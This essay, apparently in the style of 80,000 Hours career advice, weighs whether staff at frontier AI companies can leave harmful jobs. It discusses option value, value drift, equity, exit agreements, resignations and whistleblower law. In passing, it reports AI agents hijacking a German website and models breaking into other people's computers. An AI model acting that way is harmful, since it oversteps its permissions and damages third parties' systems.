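The engineer could ask every employer the right questions and still end up in a job that does harm, because someone gave her a wrong answer or the employer changed after she joined. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people who join a frontier AI company to be ready to quit. It suggests they keep asking themselves whether they could move to better work and whether anything they are doing now would make that harder.

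The argument for this rests on *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that people can change once they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner can cut down an ancient forest this year or next year, but she can't put it back. If she will soon know more about what the forest is worth, she loses the chance to use that knowledge by cutting it down now. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss matters even to someone who cares only about average results. They concluded that people should count this loss when deciding whether to do something irreversible, not that they should never do it.

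### A five-year job

Suppose the engineer takes a five-year job that has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm a year. After the first year she can find out which it is. If she would always leave a harmful job then, the job is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 12 = 25.2 units on average.

| If the job turns out to be harmful | Average value of taking it |
|---|---|
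| She always leaves after a year | 25.2 |
| She leaves half the time | 15.6 |
| She notices the harm, and leaves, a quarter of the time | 10.8 |
| She stays for all five years | 6 |

Most of the job's value comes from her willingness to leave it. If *q* is the chance that she would notice the harm and leave, the job is worth 6 + 19.2*q*. For someone who notices harm half the time, and leaves in half of those cases, *q* is only a quarter.

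Leaving doesn't undo the first year, which does 12 units of damage if the job is harmful. Some jobs do most of their harm early. If all 60 units came in the first year, perhaps because she helped publish a training method that every rival copied, the job would be worth 6 whether or not she left. Being able to quit therefore matters most in jobs where harm builds up slowly, and much less to someone founding a company.

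The engineer should also compare the job with a safer one. Suppose another employer offers her work that reliably does 4 units of good a year, or 20 over five years, and would still take her a year later. The risky job is then worth 6 + 25.6*q*, which is more than 20 only if *q* is above about 55%. So two people with the same skills and the same beliefs about the company could rightly make different choices, because one of them is more likely to leave. (All of this assumes that she can score the jobs in the first place, which DiGiovanni doubts even for plans meant to keep options open.)

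### Noticing the harm

A year in a job is rarely enough to see its effects, and AI company staff may be getting worse at seeing what goes on around them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations of it.

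Managers can also keep bad news to themselves, so an employee may never hear about an incident that would have led her to resign. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so publicly.

She might also see the harm and stop minding it. *Value drift* happens when surroundings and incentives change someone's views or aims, without any argument they would have accepted beforehand. In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 4 described how someone might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends with AI researchers, come to admire the systems, and end up agreeing that people exaggerate the risk. Expert 1 had seen a milder version: people at companies that build advanced AI tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy.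 Expert 1 attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity.

"Have or develop" covers two possibilities: optimists may be more likely to join the company, or working there may make people more optimistic. To separate the two, a researcher could ask everyone who gets a job offer how dangerous they think AI is, then ask again two years later and compare those who accepted with those who declined. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI companies.

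The closest data come from *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), in which Joey Savoie looked at a few dozen people in effective altruism and found that a large share had drifted away within about five years. But he chose the sample from his own acquaintances, and people leave a movement for many reasons unrelated to their employer.

There is better evidence that having a stake in a question changes how people judge it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same evidence from a lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement for real money. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. The participants held their roles for only an hour or so and had little money at stake, so the experiment can't show how much years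 at an AI company would change someone. It does suggest that she should judge the company before she has a stake in the conclusion.

Some people who work at AI companies stay worried or become more so. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and left alarmed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, still puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. A subtler drift may be more common, and a survey of beliefs about risk would not detect it. Someone can go on believing that AI is very dangerous while needing ever stronger reasons to leave.

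### Shares

AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. If an engineer gets $2 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years, leaving after one year costs her $1.5 million. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs".

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon quit after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon said this left him with nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. The researchers who had resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested.

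The pressure to stay should weaken as shares vest, but companies usually keep giving valued staff new shares. By her fourth year, the engineer might have as much to lose by leaving as she had in her first.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it easier for staff to sell their shares. Staff at a private company can generally sell only when the company arranges it, but once it is listed they can sell on the open market. Newly listed companies usually make staff wait first, often for about six months, and insider-trading law bars anyone from selling based on important information that isn't public. An employee who discovered a hidden danger would therefore have to keep her shares until it became public.

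Once an employee can sell her equity, she no longer needs the company to do well, and if she is already rich, she can afford to resign. Selling may also help her find her next job, because government institutes and independent evaluators might hesitate to hire someone with a stake in a company they assess.

After a company goes public, unvested shares still tie an employee to it, and she can now check daily how much she would lose by leaving. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. According to Fortune, they fell below that price within a week and were about 45% above it on 4 December. Someone with 10,000 unvested shares would have given up $830,000 by leaving at the offer price, and about $1.2 million by leaving two weeks later.

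Generous people can feel the same pull. Some Anthropic staff have pledged to give away much of their equity, and the company matches part of what they donate. If the engineer also planned to give away much of hers, she could tell herself she was staying for the charities. She might be right, but she would find that very hard to check.

### Exit agreements and bans on joining rivals

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned. The company used this threat to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours notes that the agreements also barred people from acknowledging them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because she had signed.

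Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He told The New York Times that the shares he stood to lose were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it wouldn't take back vested shares, so he seems not to have lost the money. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own departure agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

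80,000 Hours thinks a company could still pressure former staff in other ways. The engineer can ask to see the departure paperwork before she accepts the job, when she would lose only the offer by refusing to sign.

Some employers also ban staff from joining a rival for a time after they leave. California law makes nearly all such bans unenforceable, but British courts will uphold reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used bans of up to a year in Britain. Such bans don't seem to stop prominent researchers from joining rivals. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced two days apart that they were leaving Google DeepMind, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. The announcements don't show whether either had to wait.

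A ban would matter most to someone who wanted to move to a more careful company. It wouldn't have affected Coxon, who left the industry. A capabilities researcher who moves to a rival still speeds up AI, so the move may not reduce the harm.

### What changed after people resigned

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would make it cut corners later.

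His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with bringing together Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. But it offers no evidence that the senators acted because of him, and four days is very little time to negotiate such a bill from scratch.

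Much of what followed Coxon's resignation was already under way. By 4 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Two days before Coxon quit, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of the resignation (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 12 September 2026). He would have had good reason to do so even if Coxon had stayed, because OpenAI and Anthropic had spent the summer explaining how their models had broken into other people's computers.

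The resignation may still have made politicians more willing to act. A week later, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But in *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) had just called agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) reports that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

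The companies hadn't changed much either. Kokotajlo told the Senate on 30 September that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done it. He suggested that a visible slowdown in progress towards automating AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic would be a sign that they had.

Losing Coxon's labour probably made little difference to the pace of AI. A pretraining researcher at a leading company would speed up AI by more than Expert 8's figure of an hour and a half a year, but perhaps only by hours or days more.

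The people who resigned have clearly provided testimony. On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, told the New York City Council what they had seen. The council was considering a package of AI bills and had, unusually, subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner. Kokotajlo says he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly so that he could speak more freely. He has since spoken publicly in a forecast and at a Senate hearing.

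OpenAI withdrew its exit terms after former employees made them public. This is the best-documented change to follow a resignation, and also the narrowest. Unlike a demand to stop racing, this demand was specific, and the company could meet it in a few days without slowing its work.

### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Being able to leave can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might go. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO by threatening to leave, and most of them never had to. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and then nobody will be left to complain.

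Turner spent months raising objections inside the company before he quit. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes first objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, then trying to stop a military contract that he says had no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy staff, who hadn't finished evaluating them when Google signed the contract.

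That is Turner's account, and Google might describe the episode differently. If he is right, he had access to the top of the company and did nearly everything a careful employee could, but it didn't work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published online as turntrout, he argues that leaders who pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons now have three honest options: explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. He also says Anthropic defended its own red lines, so managers don't always give way.

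Hubinger spoke out without leaving Anthropic. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right about how seriously people there take the danger, that the company was trying its best, and that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon was more believable because he had given up his shares, and Hubinger because he was still in charge of the work, so each statement made the other harder to dismiss.

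If the job is harmful, staying to argue prolongs the harm. In the five-year example, another year does 12 units of harm. If winning the argument would be worth 100 units, she should stay for that year only if doing so raises the chance of winning by more than 12 percentage points. She could also argue for six months and then leave, as Turner more or less did.

Hirschman noticed that when an organisation produces something that harms everyone, people who leave still suffer from it, so they have a reason to stay and prevent the worst. That reason seems stronger as things get worse, which makes it harder to leave. An AI company fits this pattern almost perfectly, because someone who resigns is no safer from a rogue AI than someone who stays, and the argument for having careful people inside seems strongest just before a catastrophe. The engineer would need to ask what she had prevented in the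 past year.

### Legal protection for speaking up

Whistleblower laws make speaking up less risky for an employee by forbidding her employer to punish her for it. How much they help depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate |
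| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Staff of companies listed in the US | Suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
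| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US proposal, 2025) | Employees and contractors working on AI | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public | The employer, regulators or Congress |

SB 53 also makes the largest developers run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. The law would probably cover the engineer on a safety team. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, because he built models rather than managing their risks. None of the laws in force clearly protects someone who, like him, warns the public about a danger without alleging that anyone broke the law.

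Anthropic's staff gained one more protection when the company went public, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers listed companies. An employee who believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a model's dangers could now report it to a federal agency. She would have nothing to report under that law if the company had described the dangers accurately and carried on anyway.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, is still a proposal. It would fill the biggest gap in American whistleblower law by protecting people in every state and every kind of AI job who report serious dangers.

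All these laws help people who speak up more than people who leave. A court can order a company to rehire someone it fired for making a report, but an employee who resigns over a danger normally loses her unvested shares, like anyone else who quits.

### Preparing to leave

Savings are the simplest preparation. If the engineer spends $7,000 a month and might need nine months to find another job, she needs $63,000 saved outside her employer's shares. She could save that quickly on an AI company's salary, as long as she doesn't get used to spending it all. Savings won't make her notice that her work is harmful, though, and they won't solve every practical problem. For example, someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has only 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor or another way to stay.

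Friends outside the company could help with that. 80,000 Hours' top piece of advice is to keep in close contact with people who share her concerns. It warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. But she can't tell her friends anything confidential, which may include the facts that matter most. Worried outsiders also influence one another, and some of them have jobs that depend on AI seeming dangerous, so she should keep at least one friend who disagrees with them.

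Before she starts, she could also write down what would make her leave. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model that failed its own safety test, or if she spends most of six months on work that mainly makes models more capable. The lawsuit experiment is a reason to do this before she has a side.

Karnofsky's objection to fixed promises to pause also applies to her condition for leaving, because she can't foresee the circumstances she will face. A strict condition might make her leave a job that was doing good. In the five-year example, if she wrongly left a good job a fifth of the time, she would lose 4.8 units on average, a quarter of the maximum gain from being able to leave. Nobody can stop her from rewriting the condition either, as Anthropic rewrote its policy. A reasonable compromise is to give a copy to two outside friends and agree that, if the condition is met,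 she has to persuade them that she should stay.

An employee who declines equity has no shares to lose by leaving, but this is the most expensive way to prepare. She gives up money that she could donate or live on after leaving, which makes it harder to follow the advice to save. Some Anthropic staff think their shares affect their judgement far less than their friends and status do. They may be right, though people are poor judges of what influences them. An employee who holds shares may also be more persuasive, because she can tell colleagues that slowing down would cost her money too.

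The case for declining equity is strongest if she will help decide whether a model is safe to release, since other people need to trust that judgement. It is weaker if she will be guarding model weights, because her employer's interest in preventing theft mostly matches the public's. Instead of declining all of it, she could ask for more of her pay in cash, or sell her shares as soon as she is allowed to and plan as if her unvested shares were worth nothing. If she has done all this and still thinks she would probably stay in a harmful job, she should take the safer job.
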